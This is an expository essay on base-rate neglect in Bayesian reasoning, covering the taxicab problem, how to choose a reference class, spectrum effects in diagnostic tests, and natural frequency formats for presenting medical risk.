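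## Which base rate should count

Researchers mark 80% as a wrong answer to the cab problem because Bayes' theorem gives 41% if the prior probability is 15%, the share of the city's cabs that are green. But the theorem doesn't specify where a prior should come from. Several philosophers and psychologists have argued that the stated base rate is often a doubtful choice, so people who depart from it may not be making a mistake. Doctors face the same difficulty because each patient belongs to many groups with different rates of disease.

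### Whether 80% can be a reasonable answer

The 15% is the green cabs' share of all cabs in the city, while the question is about a cab that hit someone at night. In a comment on *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs*, a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, a reader imagines that the larger, blue company hires carefully, tracks its cabs and docks drivers' pay for recklessness. It could then own 85% of the cabs but have only 10% of the accidents. Of 100 accidents, 90 would involve green cabs, and the witness would call 72 of those green, along with 2 of the 10 blue ones. The chance that a cab the witness called green was green would be 72 in 74, or 97%.

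Mandel cites the philosophers Isaac Levi and Ilkka Niiniluoto among the many who have pointed out that priors need not equal base rates. A prior is how probable someone thinks a hypothesis is, given everything they know before seeing the new evidence, and they may know something that makes the stated frequency a poor guide. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes being required to adopt a base rate as one's probability from being permitted to. Levi also allows for a person having no definite probability. If we knew only that green cabs cause between 5% and 50% of such accidents, the probability that the cab was green could be anywhere from 17% to 80% after the witness's report.

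Someone who answers 80% might therefore be applying Bayes' theorem correctly, starting from even prior odds. This is why Okasha (2000), in *Bayes, Levi, and the taxicabs*, denies that answers to the cab problem show whether people reasoned according to Bayesian principles.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen went further in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). His example is a patient who has either disease A or disease B. The diseases are equally deadly without treatment, and combining the two treatments is dangerous. A is 19 times as common as B, but a test that is right for 80% of patients with either disease indicates B. The chance of B is only 4 in 23, or 17%, once the base rate is included, but Cohen thought the patient should choose the treatment for B. He argued that a hospital administrator who wants as many correct diagnoses as possible should use the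 base rate. A patient, however, is concerned with their own case, and how common A is in the population may have no bearing on what is making them ill.

This is hard to accept once we count the patients. Of 2,000 people in this position, 1,900 have A and 100 have B. The test result is B for 380 of those with A and 80 of those with B. If all 460 choose the treatment for B, 80 get the right treatment, and if they all choose the treatment for A, 380 do. Even a patient who cares only about their own survival has a better chance with the treatment for A, unless they know something that sets them apart from the others. Cohen's argument is more convincing as a warning to check where a frequency came from. If A is common only because of an outbreak in one distant city, a patient who has never been there has no reason to start from odds of 19 to 1.

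The philosopher Michael Levin, who also defends 80%, finds it surprising that a cab could probably be one colour when a reliable witness has identified it as the other. He objects that we would then often have to be suspicious of reliable witnesses. But the suspicion applies only to reports of the rarer colour. When the witness reports blue, the more common colour, the report is right 68 times out of 71, or 96%.

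### A witness who knows the city

*Base Rates in Bayesian Inference* (Birnbaum, 1983) objects that 41% is correct only if the witness makes errors at the same rates on the street as in the court's test. The witness may know that most of the city's cabs are blue and therefore hesitate to call a cab green unless it looks very green.

Signal detection theory, which Birnbaum used, treats this as a choice of cut-off. Suppose green and blue cabs seen at night produce two overlapping bell curves of "greenness", and the witness says "green" when a cab falls above the cut-off. A cut-off halfway between the centres of the curves could give the 80% accuracy for each colour that the court found. But if 85% of cabs are blue, a witness who wants to be right as often as possible should set the cut-off higher. On this model, the best cut-off would identify only 43% of green cabs but mistake only 3% of blue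 ones for green.

Of 1,000 accidents, 150 would involve green cabs and 850 would involve blue ones. This witness would call 64 of the green cabs and 26 of the blue cabs green, so a report of "green" would be right 71% of the time. The witness would also be right in 89% of all cases instead of 80%. If the witness instead chose a cut-off that made 15% of all reports "green", to match the share of the city's cabs that are green, such a report would be right 59% of the time.

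Baratgin and Politzer (2006) note in *Is the mind Bayesian?* that signal detection theory can predict answers like those of people who neglect base rates. Few participants are likely to have reasoned this way, but the analysis shows that the 41% answer depends on an assumption the problem never states. The assumption is reasonable for a laboratory test with a fixed cut-off but less safe for a radiologist, who judges unclear images while knowing roughly how common cancer is.

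### Laboratory problems and real judgments

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, criticises the experiments more broadly, arguing that few tasks fit Bayes' theorem closely enough for a departure from its answer to prove an error. In Koehler's view, researchers should first check the theorem's assumptions and find out what participants were trying to do and how they understood the task. Koehler also objects that experiments supply exact base rates, while real ones are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable. *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), a commentary on Koehler's article, suggests that the fallacy may not be definable in natural settings, where information doesn't come neatly divided into base rates and facts about the individual.

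Baratgin and Politzer start from the subjective theory of probability, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief given everything they know and believe. On this theory, nobody can judge whether a single answer is correct without knowing the person's other beliefs. Participants may not believe the base rate in the instructions, or may interpret it differently, and Baratgin and Politzer doubt that any experiment could fully avoid this problem.

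These objections have much less force against problems that specify the population. Casscells and colleagues asked about someone whose symptoms were unknown, and Kahneman and Tversky told participants that they had drawn the descriptions at random from a set of 100, 30 of which described engineers. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* reports that people neglect the base rate considerably less when they watch the random sampling or do it themselves. Participants in Kahneman and Tversky's study may therefore have neglected the base rate partly because they didn't believe the sampling was random or didn't think about it.

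Levi's argument can't explain all base-rate neglect, because people also neglect base rates that they have good reason to accept. The psychology students who thought that Tom W. was probably studying computer science also expected personality tests to be wrong most of the time. In Bar-Hillel's suicide problem, the base rate described the same population as the question, so no other base rate could be more relevant. Tversky and Kahneman also tried a version of the cab problem in which the two companies were the same size but one had 85% of the accidents. The median answer was 60%, which would be correct if the other company had 27% of the accidents instead of 15%. People gave the base rate more weight when it described accidents, as Levi's argument suggests they should, but still too little.

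Doubting the base rate also doesn't justify giving the likelihood as the answer. In the mammogram problem, a positive result would mean an 80% chance of cancer only if the woman's chance before the test was about 32%. Someone who doesn't trust the stated 1% could give a range, or say only that a positive mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by about eight.

An unusual prior also can't justify answers that contradict each other. Villejoubert and Mandel's participants often gave probabilities for a hypothesis and its opposite that didn't add up to 100%, and no prior could make both answers right. Baratgin and Politzer's own definition of a Bayesian includes obeying the rules of probability. Doubts about the base rate don't justify ignoring the false positive rate either. In two experiments with over 900 people, Stanovich and West (1998), in *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, found that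 those who saw the false positive rate as relevant, and adjusted for it properly, scored higher on tests of cognitive ability and reasoned better on other tasks.

Part of the dispute is about which claim researchers are testing. In the lawyer-engineer study, the base rate affected people's answers, but far too little. This contradicts both the claim that people ignore base rates completely and the claim that they use them correctly. Koehler (1997), in *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research*, agrees that how the literature reads depends on which claim researchers start from, and thinks they should no longer start from the claim that people use base rates as Bayes' theorem requires.

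Koehler thinks people almost always use base rates to some extent, and use them more when they have learned them through experience. A study of medical residents by Rottman and colleagues, described in the Psychonomic Society's *#goCRPI*, provides some evidence of this among doctors. The residents read five case descriptions and, for each, divided 100% among the possible diagnoses. They then estimated how common each diagnosis was among patients coming to the hospital. They tended to assign higher probabilities to diagnoses they thought were more common. This doesn't show that they gave prevalence enough weight or knew the true prevalence. Because they estimated prevalence last, their diagnoses could also have influenced those estimates.

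Other commentators accepted much of Koehler's criticism but thought it went too far. *Nuancing should not imply neglecting* (1996) warns against treating the effects as "explained away", and *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) argues for keeping both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. That position seems better, because Koehler and the other critics have shown that an answer other than 41% to the cab problem can be defensible, but not that a doctor who gives a test's sensitivity as the patient's chance of disease is reasoning well.

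### Choosing a group for one patient

The reference class is the group of people whose disease frequency serves as the starting probability for an individual. Mandel gives the example of a real woman with a positive mammogram. The base rate for 40-year-old women will be too low for her if she has several characteristics that raise the risk of breast cancer, and too high if she has characteristics that lower it. Ideally, she would use the base rate among women exactly like her, but no such group exists.

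The choice can matter more than the test result. Suppose that someone has the marker from the running example, which multiplies the odds of disease by nine, and that the doctor can find four disease frequencies. (The figures are invented, apart from the 0.1% used throughout.)

| Reference class | Share with the disease | Chance of disease after a positive marker |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 0.1% | 0.9% |
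| People of the same age | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| People of the same age with an affected parent | 1.5% | 12% |
| People with the same symptom | 10% | 50% |

The marker is equally strong evidence in every row, but the posterior ranges from under 1% to 50%. Each figure is correct for the group it describes. If the doctor knew only the person's age and the marker result, 4.3% would be the right answer. Once the doctor learns about the symptom, 4.3% is out of date because it omits relevant information.

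The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This rules out the general population here, but it may not decide between people with the symptom and people with an affected parent. Neither group contains the other, and perhaps nobody has counted the people who are in both. The doctor could start from 10% and raise it to allow for the family history, but doing this properly requires knowing how much an affected parent raises the odds among people who already have the symptom. That increase may be smaller than in the general population.

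Narrower groups are also smaller, so their base rates are less certain. If the 10% came from a clinic where 4 of 40 patients had the disease, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 24%. The posterior could then range from roughly 20% to 75%. The general population's base rate may be far more precise, but that helps little if it describes people unlike the patient.

Mandel suggests that the woman could start from the base rate for her age group and adjust it for whatever else she knows about herself. This adjustment could be biased. If people are too optimistic about their own health, they will give too little weight to characteristics that raise their risk and too much to those that lower it.

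### Counting a symptom twice

A narrower reference class can also lead a doctor to count a symptom twice, first by starting from the disease frequency among people with the symptom, and then by treating the symptom as new evidence.

Suppose the symptom occurs in 80 of the 100 patients in the running example and in 720 of the 99,900 people without the disease. The symptom's likelihood ratio is 80% / 0.72%, or 111. Of the 800 people with the symptom, 80 have the disease, which is the 10% in the table. If the marker is equally accurate among people with the symptom, 72 of those 80 patients have it, and so do 72 of the 720 people without the disease. Someone with both the symptom and the marker therefore has a 50% chance of disease.

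| Calculation | Posterior odds | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|
| General population, then symptom and marker: 1/999 × 111 × 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| People with the symptom, then marker: 1/9 × 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| People with the symptom, then symptom and marker: 1/9 × 111 × 9 | 111 to 1 | 99% |

The first two calculations are correct. The third counts the symptom twice, once to choose the group and again as evidence, which turns an even chance into near certainty.

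In practice, it is usually harder to notice that the marker has been counted twice. If family doctors refer people to a clinic because they carry the marker, the share of the clinic's patients who have the disease already reflects the marker. A specialist who starts from that share and multiplies the odds by nine again will overestimate the risk. Similarly, the 5% starting probability for patients with chronic back pain already accounts for the pain, so a doctor can raise it because of an HLA-B27 result but not because of the pain itself.

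Doctors can also count the base rate twice. A radiologist who reports "a 30% chance of cancer" may have already considered the patient's age and how common cancer is at that age. If so, another doctor shouldn't combine the 30% with the base rate again, as if it came only from the image. Koehler notes that people can sometimes safely ignore base rates when the information they have is redundant, as it would be here.

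### Why a test's accuracy depends on who takes it

Changing the reference class can change the likelihood ratio as well as the prior. Clinicians call this a spectrum effect because the ratio depends on the range of people, with and without the disease, who take the test.

Sensitivity is an average over mild and severe cases. If a test detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, its sensitivity will be 88% in a hospital where four in five cases are severe, and 67% in a screening programme where four in five are mild. HLA-B27, for instance, is less common among patients with the broader diagnosis that includes people whose X-rays don't yet show definite damage.

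The false positive rate is an average over people without the disease, who may be healthy or have a similar condition. Suppose the marker in the running example is present in 10% of healthy people but in 30% of people who have the symptom for some other reason. Of the 720 people with the symptom but not the disease, 216 would then carry the marker, compared with 72 of the 80 patients. The posterior probability of disease would be 25% instead of 50%.

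*Spectrum Bias in the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* (Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues, 1992) reports a large spectrum effect for a dipstick test for urinary tract infection. Before the test, doctors estimated the chance of infection at above 50% for 107 patients, who had many typical symptoms, and at 50% or less for the other 259.

| Chance of infection before the test | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a positive result | Likelihood ratio of a negative result |
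|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 92% | 58% | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| 50% or less | 56% | 22% | 2.5 | 0.56 |

The test detected a much larger share of infections in patients with typical symptoms, but a positive result was weaker evidence of infection in these patients because so many of the uninfected ones also tested positive. A negative result was much stronger evidence, and cut the odds of infection to about a fifth of what they had been. Pooling all 366 patients would give a single sensitivity and false positive rate that described neither group well.

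Studies that recruit patients and healthy people separately tend to make tests look better than they are. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) found that odds ratios from such studies were about three times as high as those from studies of the people who would take the test in a clinic. If the odds ratio of the marker in the running example were inflated by the same factor, its real value would be 27 instead of 81. With sensitivity and specificity still equal, a positive result would multiply the odds by 5.2 instead of 9, giving someone with the symptom a 37% chance of disease instead of 50%.

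### How much accuracy changes with prevalence

If a test's error rates depend on the patients tested, its accuracy should vary between places where the disease is rare and places where it is common. *Variation of a Test's Sensitivity and Specificity with Disease Prevalence* (Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues, 2013) re-analysed 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, covering 416 studies, and estimated how accuracy changed between the lowest and highest prevalence in each meta-analysis.

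The change in sensitivity or specificity ranged from 0 to 40 percentage points. It was statistically significant for at least one of the two measures in 8 of the 23 meta-analyses. Each meta-analysis had only 10 to 39 studies, so a real change could have gone undetected in some of the others. Overall, specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity showed no consistent pattern.

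Prevalence itself probably doesn't cause most of this. Leeflang and colleagues think the mix of patients is a likely explanation, since places with more disease also tend to have more people with similar complaints. Expectations could contribute when a person interprets the test. Like Birnbaum's witness, a radiologist who expects more disease may call more unclear images positive. But that should also raise sensitivity, which showed no general rise in the pooled results.

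A fall in specificity partly offsets the advantage of testing people at higher risk. In the running example, if accuracy stays the same, the chance of disease after a positive marker is 0.9% in the general population and 50% in people with the symptom. If specificity among people with the symptom is 80% instead of 90%, their chance is only 33%. If it is 50%, a fall of 40 points and the largest change that Leeflang and colleagues found, their chance is only 17%. Leeflang and colleagues advise doctors to rely on accuracy studies from settings where the disease is about as common as it is among their own patients.

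## Presenting risk so that the posterior can be seen

A doctor who has chosen a suitable base rate and knows how accurate the marker is among similar patients still has to combine the figures. Most people get this wrong when the figures are percentages. They do better with counts of people, because counts require less calculation.

### The same test in percentages and in counts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, set the breast-screening problem in both forms.

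| | Percentages | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% of women have breast cancer | 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer |
| Sensitivity | 80% of women with cancer test positive | 8 of these 10 test positive |
| False positive rate | 9.6% of women without cancer test positive | 95 of the other 990 test positive |
| Calculation | (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) | 8 / (8 + 95) |
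| Answer | 7.8% | 7.8% |

The percentages column doesn't show that the 80% applies to a small group and the 9.6% to a large one. To compare true positives with false positives, a reader has to multiply 80% by 1% and 9.6% by 99%. The counts column already reflects the group sizes. The 95 false positives outnumber the 8 true positives because they come from 990 women instead of 10. To find the posterior, the reader only has to divide 8 by the sum of 8 and 95.

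Someone using the counts can safely ignore the base rate of 10 cancers in 1,000 women, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect it.

This works only if all the counts come from one population, in which case they are called natural frequencies. Counts from separate groups, such as those in case-control studies, can mislead as badly as percentages. For example, 800 of 1,000 women with cancer and 96 of 1,000 women without it test positive. A reader who divides 800 by 896 will get an 89% probability of cancer after a positive test, which ignores the base rate.

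Describing groups instead of individuals isn't enough either. In a smaller experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 students problems whose percentages described either one person's chances or shares of a group. The students solved about 12% of the problems about one person's chances and 11% of those about shares of a group.

### How many people get the right answer

The main experiment involved 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved two versions of 15 problems. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage accepted an answer only if it was exact, apart from rounding, and the student's written working showed a correct method.

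The long versions gave three figures, as in the table above. The short versions gave only the number of women who test positive (103 of 1,000) and the number who have cancer and test positive (8 of 1,000).

| | Correct with percentages | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Long version | 16% | 46% |
| Short version | 28% | 50% |

In the long version, counts nearly tripled the success rate. They also reduced the inverse fallacy from 15% of answers to 8%. But some students still chose the wrong denominator. In about a fifth of answers to the short version with counts, they divided the true positives by the whole population, which gives 8 out of 1,000 in the breast-screening problem.

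Counts help doctors too. In a reply to critics, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of doctors reached the correct answer with counts, and that counts improved their answers to all four diagnostic problems in the study.

These success rates are higher than usual. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) describes a meta-analysis of twenty years of research on natural frequencies. In the full results, published in 2017, the average success rate was 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies therefore made correct answers about six times as common, but roughly three in four people still got the answer wrong.

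### Why counts help

Navarrete and Mandel (2016) write in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* that Kahneman and Tversky had already noticed that people reason better with frequencies. The dispute is mainly about why frequencies help.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that human minds are adapted to counts. They imagine an experienced doctor in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 people. Ten had a certain disease. Eight of those ten had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the others. When a new patient has the symptom, the doctor needs to remember only the 8 and the 95 to estimate the chance of disease. People and animals learned from experience one case at a time long before anyone used percentages, which became common only in the 19th century.

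The rival explanation is that counts make it easier to see which groups are parts of other groups. For example, readers can easily see that the 8 women with cancer and a positive result are among the 103 women with a positive result. Hefter and colleagues call this the nested sets account, and they call the first explanation the ecological rationality account.

The effects of counts and nested groups are hard to separate because natural frequencies involve both. The short version with percentages comes closest to separating them, because it gives the nested groups (0.8% within 10.3%) without counts. It raised the success rate from 16% to 28%, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on counts. Counts raised the rate further, to 50%, but not necessarily because human minds evolved to use them. Many people probably find 8 out of 103 easier to understand than 0.8% divided by 10.3%. Gigerenzer and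 Hoffrage based their own predictions on the simpler arithmetic, which would help whatever format human minds evolved to use.

Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave problems to 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those who were good with numbers. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, found that differences in how people process information predicted their success. Both results fit the nested sets account, which holds that people work through the groups deliberately, better than the view that people handle counts automatically. If they did so automatically, counts should help nearly everyone. The results are not decisive, because a person could grasp the counts automatically and still fail at the division.

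*Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* reports that people reasoned better when the information was on cards they could move around, even if the cards gave the probabilities of single events. This poses a problem for the view that people need counts. It also poses one for the nested sets account, because the improvement didn't come simply from showing all the groups and subgroups.

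The nested sets account, combined with easier arithmetic, seems to explain more of the evidence. Either account supports advising writers to take all the counts from one population and make clear which groups are subsets of which.

### Trees, grids and other diagrams

A frequency tree starts with the whole population and divides it in steps. In the running example, 100,000 people split into 100 with the disease and 99,900 without it. The 100 then split into 90 carriers and 10 non-carriers, and the 99,900 into 9,990 carriers and 89,910 non-carriers. To find the posterior, a reader must notice that the 90 and the 9,990 need to be added together, though they are on different branches. A double tree shows this by rejoining the branches underneath, so that the two groups combine into one of 10,080 carriers.

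In a frequency grid, each small square represents one person. A grid of 1,000 squares for the mammogram problem would have 10 coloured squares for the women with cancer and 103 crosses for the positive results. Only 8 of the crosses would be on coloured squares. A unit square shows each group as an area proportional to its share of the population.

One participant in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's research invented a diagram that works with percentages and represents the population as a beam. If the beam is a metre long, the people with the disease in the running example take up 1 millimetre at one end, and the 90% of them who carry the marker take up 0.9 millimetres. People without the disease take up the other 999 millimetres, and the 10% of them who carry the marker take up 99.9 millimetres. Laying the two groups of carriers side by side shows how small a proportion of carriers have the disease.

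### What people remember after training

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) compared teaching people to put probabilities into Bayes' theorem with teaching them to turn probabilities into frequency grids or trees. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, a 2026 review, summarises the results. Before training, almost nobody could solve the problems. Afterwards, the success rate was about 60% in the formula group and 75–90% in the grid and tree groups. Five weeks later, the formula group's success rate had fallen to about 20%, while the grid and tree groups still did well.

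The formula group's success rate at the later test was much higher, about 70%, when Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer offered a reward for good performance. Some participants said they had practised to earn the bonus. People can evidently learn to use the formula, but they seem to forget it sooner if they don't practise.

In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio describes a similar experiment in which 113 students learned to use the theorem, a two-by-two table, a grid or a tree. All four groups did equally well right after the lesson, but four weeks later the theorem group solved fewer problems than the others. A test on the day of a course can therefore miss the main advantage of teaching with counts.

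The choice of diagram also matters. *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* compares four courses, all of which improved students' reasoning. The double tree worked best and was the only method that suited students at every level of mathematical achievement. The unit square suited strong students better than weak ones.

Practice alone may bring much of the benefit of short training. In *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026) gave 256 adults in Britain problems in natural frequencies. They solved four problems on the first day and six new ones on the second, then repeated the original four immediately and again 8–10 days later. During the six new problems, some participants saw the important numbers highlighted, and others watched a 32-second animation of the groups in the problem dividing. Participants in both conditions were also told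 whether each answer was right. A third group received no help.

The table shows the results for participants whose task was to find the share of people with a positive result who had the disease.

| Help during practice | Correct at first | Immediately after practice | 8–10 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 60% | 59% |
| Highlighting and feedback | 39% | 66% | 64% |
| Animation and feedback | 49% | 71% | 66% |

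The group without help improved about as much as the others. The same was true among participants who estimated what share of people with a negative result were free of the disease. When participants switched to the kind of question they hadn't practised, they answered between 54% and 65% correctly.

Pighin and colleagues acknowledge that using the same numbers in each test may have exaggerated the improvement, because participants could have become familiar with the problems' structure. Even so, roughly four in ten answers were wrong after the delay. Practice might also help explain why Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students, who each solved 30 problems, did better than the average in the meta-analysis.

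Natural frequencies become clumsy when a patient has several tests. A tree for one test ends in four groups, for two tests in eight, and for three in sixteen. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, suggest odds and likelihood ratios as a possible alternative, since each new result needs only one more multiplication.

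### Rewriting a claim about a risk factor

Most reports about risk factors need only a single result, so natural frequencies suit them well. Writers should replace a claim like "most patients with X have Y" with three figures: how common Y is, how many people with Y get X, and how many without Y do. The table does this for two claims, using the Australian coeliac figures and the rough Swiss estimates for lung cancer.

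| Typical claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Nearly all people with coeliac disease carry certain gene variants. | Of 1,000 adults, about 560 carry one of the variants, and about 13 of them have coeliac disease. Almost none of the other 440 have it. |
| Most men who get lung cancer have smoked. | Of 1,000 men, about 570 smoke or used to smoke, and about 60 of them get lung cancer during their lives. So do about 7 of the 430 who have never smoked. |

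The two original claims sound alike, but only the rewritten versions show how much higher the risk is for men who have smoked.

All three parts of the rewritten claim are necessary. Readers need the risk among non-carriers to tell whether the factor makes any difference, and the frequency of the factor to tell whether a few people have it or half the population does.

Giving only the ratio of the two risks would be even worse. On these figures, the gene variants multiply the risk of coeliac disease about 250-fold, and smoking multiplies men's risk of lung cancer about sevenfold. A reader who saw only the ratios would probably worry more about the genes, although a smoker is more likely to get lung cancer than a carrier is to have coeliac disease.

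A writer who has only a case-control study needs a base rate from elsewhere. If there isn't a reliable one, the writer can honestly say only that nobody yet knows how many people with the factor will get the disease.

### Questions to ask about any such claim

Readers often meet only the original kind of claim. These questions show what is missing from it:

1. How many people without the disease also have the factor?
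2. How common is the disease, among which people and over what period?
3. What is the risk for people with the factor, and what is it for people without it?
4. Do the figures come from one population, or did researchers recruit patients and healthy people separately?
5. How did the researchers define the factor, and how many people fit the definition?

The answers to the first two questions are often enough for a quick estimate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggest dividing the base rate of the disease by the false positive rate when the disease is rare, nearly all patients have the marker, and most positive results are false. In their example of an HIV test with a base rate of 0.2% and a false positive rate of 2%, the shortcut gives a 10% chance of infection after a positive result, compared with an exact answer of 9%.

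A claim about heart disease shows why the questions are useful. Northwestern Medicine's *Nearly Everyone Has at Least One Risk Factor Before a Heart Attack* (2025) reported that more than 99% of people who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure had a less than ideal level of at least one risk factor beforehand. According to the announcement, this refutes the idea that such events often strike "without warning signs".

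It was based on *Very High Prevalence of Nonoptimally Controlled Traditional Risk Factors at the Onset* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study that followed 9,341,100 adults in South Korea and 6,803 in the United States rather than recruiting patients and controls separately. The Korean group had 601,025 cardiovascular events in about 13 years, and between 99.3% and 99.7% of the people affected had a risk factor beforehand, depending on the type of event.

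The announcement omits how many people without such an event also had at least one risk factor. In *Suboptimal Risk Factor Levels are Nearly Universal at Onset of CVD*, Halsey (2025) reports that the figures were 98.4% for the Koreans and 97.6% for the Americans.

If each event happened to a different person, and 99.5% of those people had a risk factor, the results for every 10,000 Koreans look like this:

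| | Had an event | Had no event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one risk factor | 640 | 9,207 | 9,847 |
| No risk factor | 3 | 150 | 153 |
| Total | 643 | 9,357 | 10,000 |

A person who learns that they have at least one of the risk factors should raise their estimated risk from 6.4% to 6.5%. In the American group, which was older and was followed for longer, the same calculation gives a rise from 17.5% to 17.7%. Koreans with no risk factor had a risk of only about 2%, but there were very few of them, and they were probably younger on average, which would explain part of the difference.

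Almost everyone had a risk factor because the definition was easy to meet. A person qualified by having ever smoked, taking treatment for blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar, or having a single reading at or above the cut-off at any visit. The cut-offs were low, at 120/80 for blood pressure, 200 mg/dL for total cholesterol and 100 mg/dL for fasting glucose. People who later had an event had made a median of four visits beforehand, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Nearly Everyone Has One or More CV Risk Factors Before a CVD* (2025), so most had several chances to reach a cut-off.

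Lee and colleagues were responding to claims that coronary heart disease often occurs in people without the traditional risk factors, and their figures contradict those claims, at least on this definition. The figures don't weaken the case for lowering blood pressure or giving up smoking, because a cause that nearly everyone shares can still produce most of the disease. But the "warning" also applied to 98.4% of the people who had no event, so it can't be used to identify who is in danger.

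When the study used stricter cut-offs, such as blood pressure of 140/90 and current smoking only, between 90% and 95% of patients still had at least one risk factor. Far fewer healthy people may meet these cut-offs, which would make meeting them a more useful warning, but neither the announcement nor Halsey's article reports how many do.
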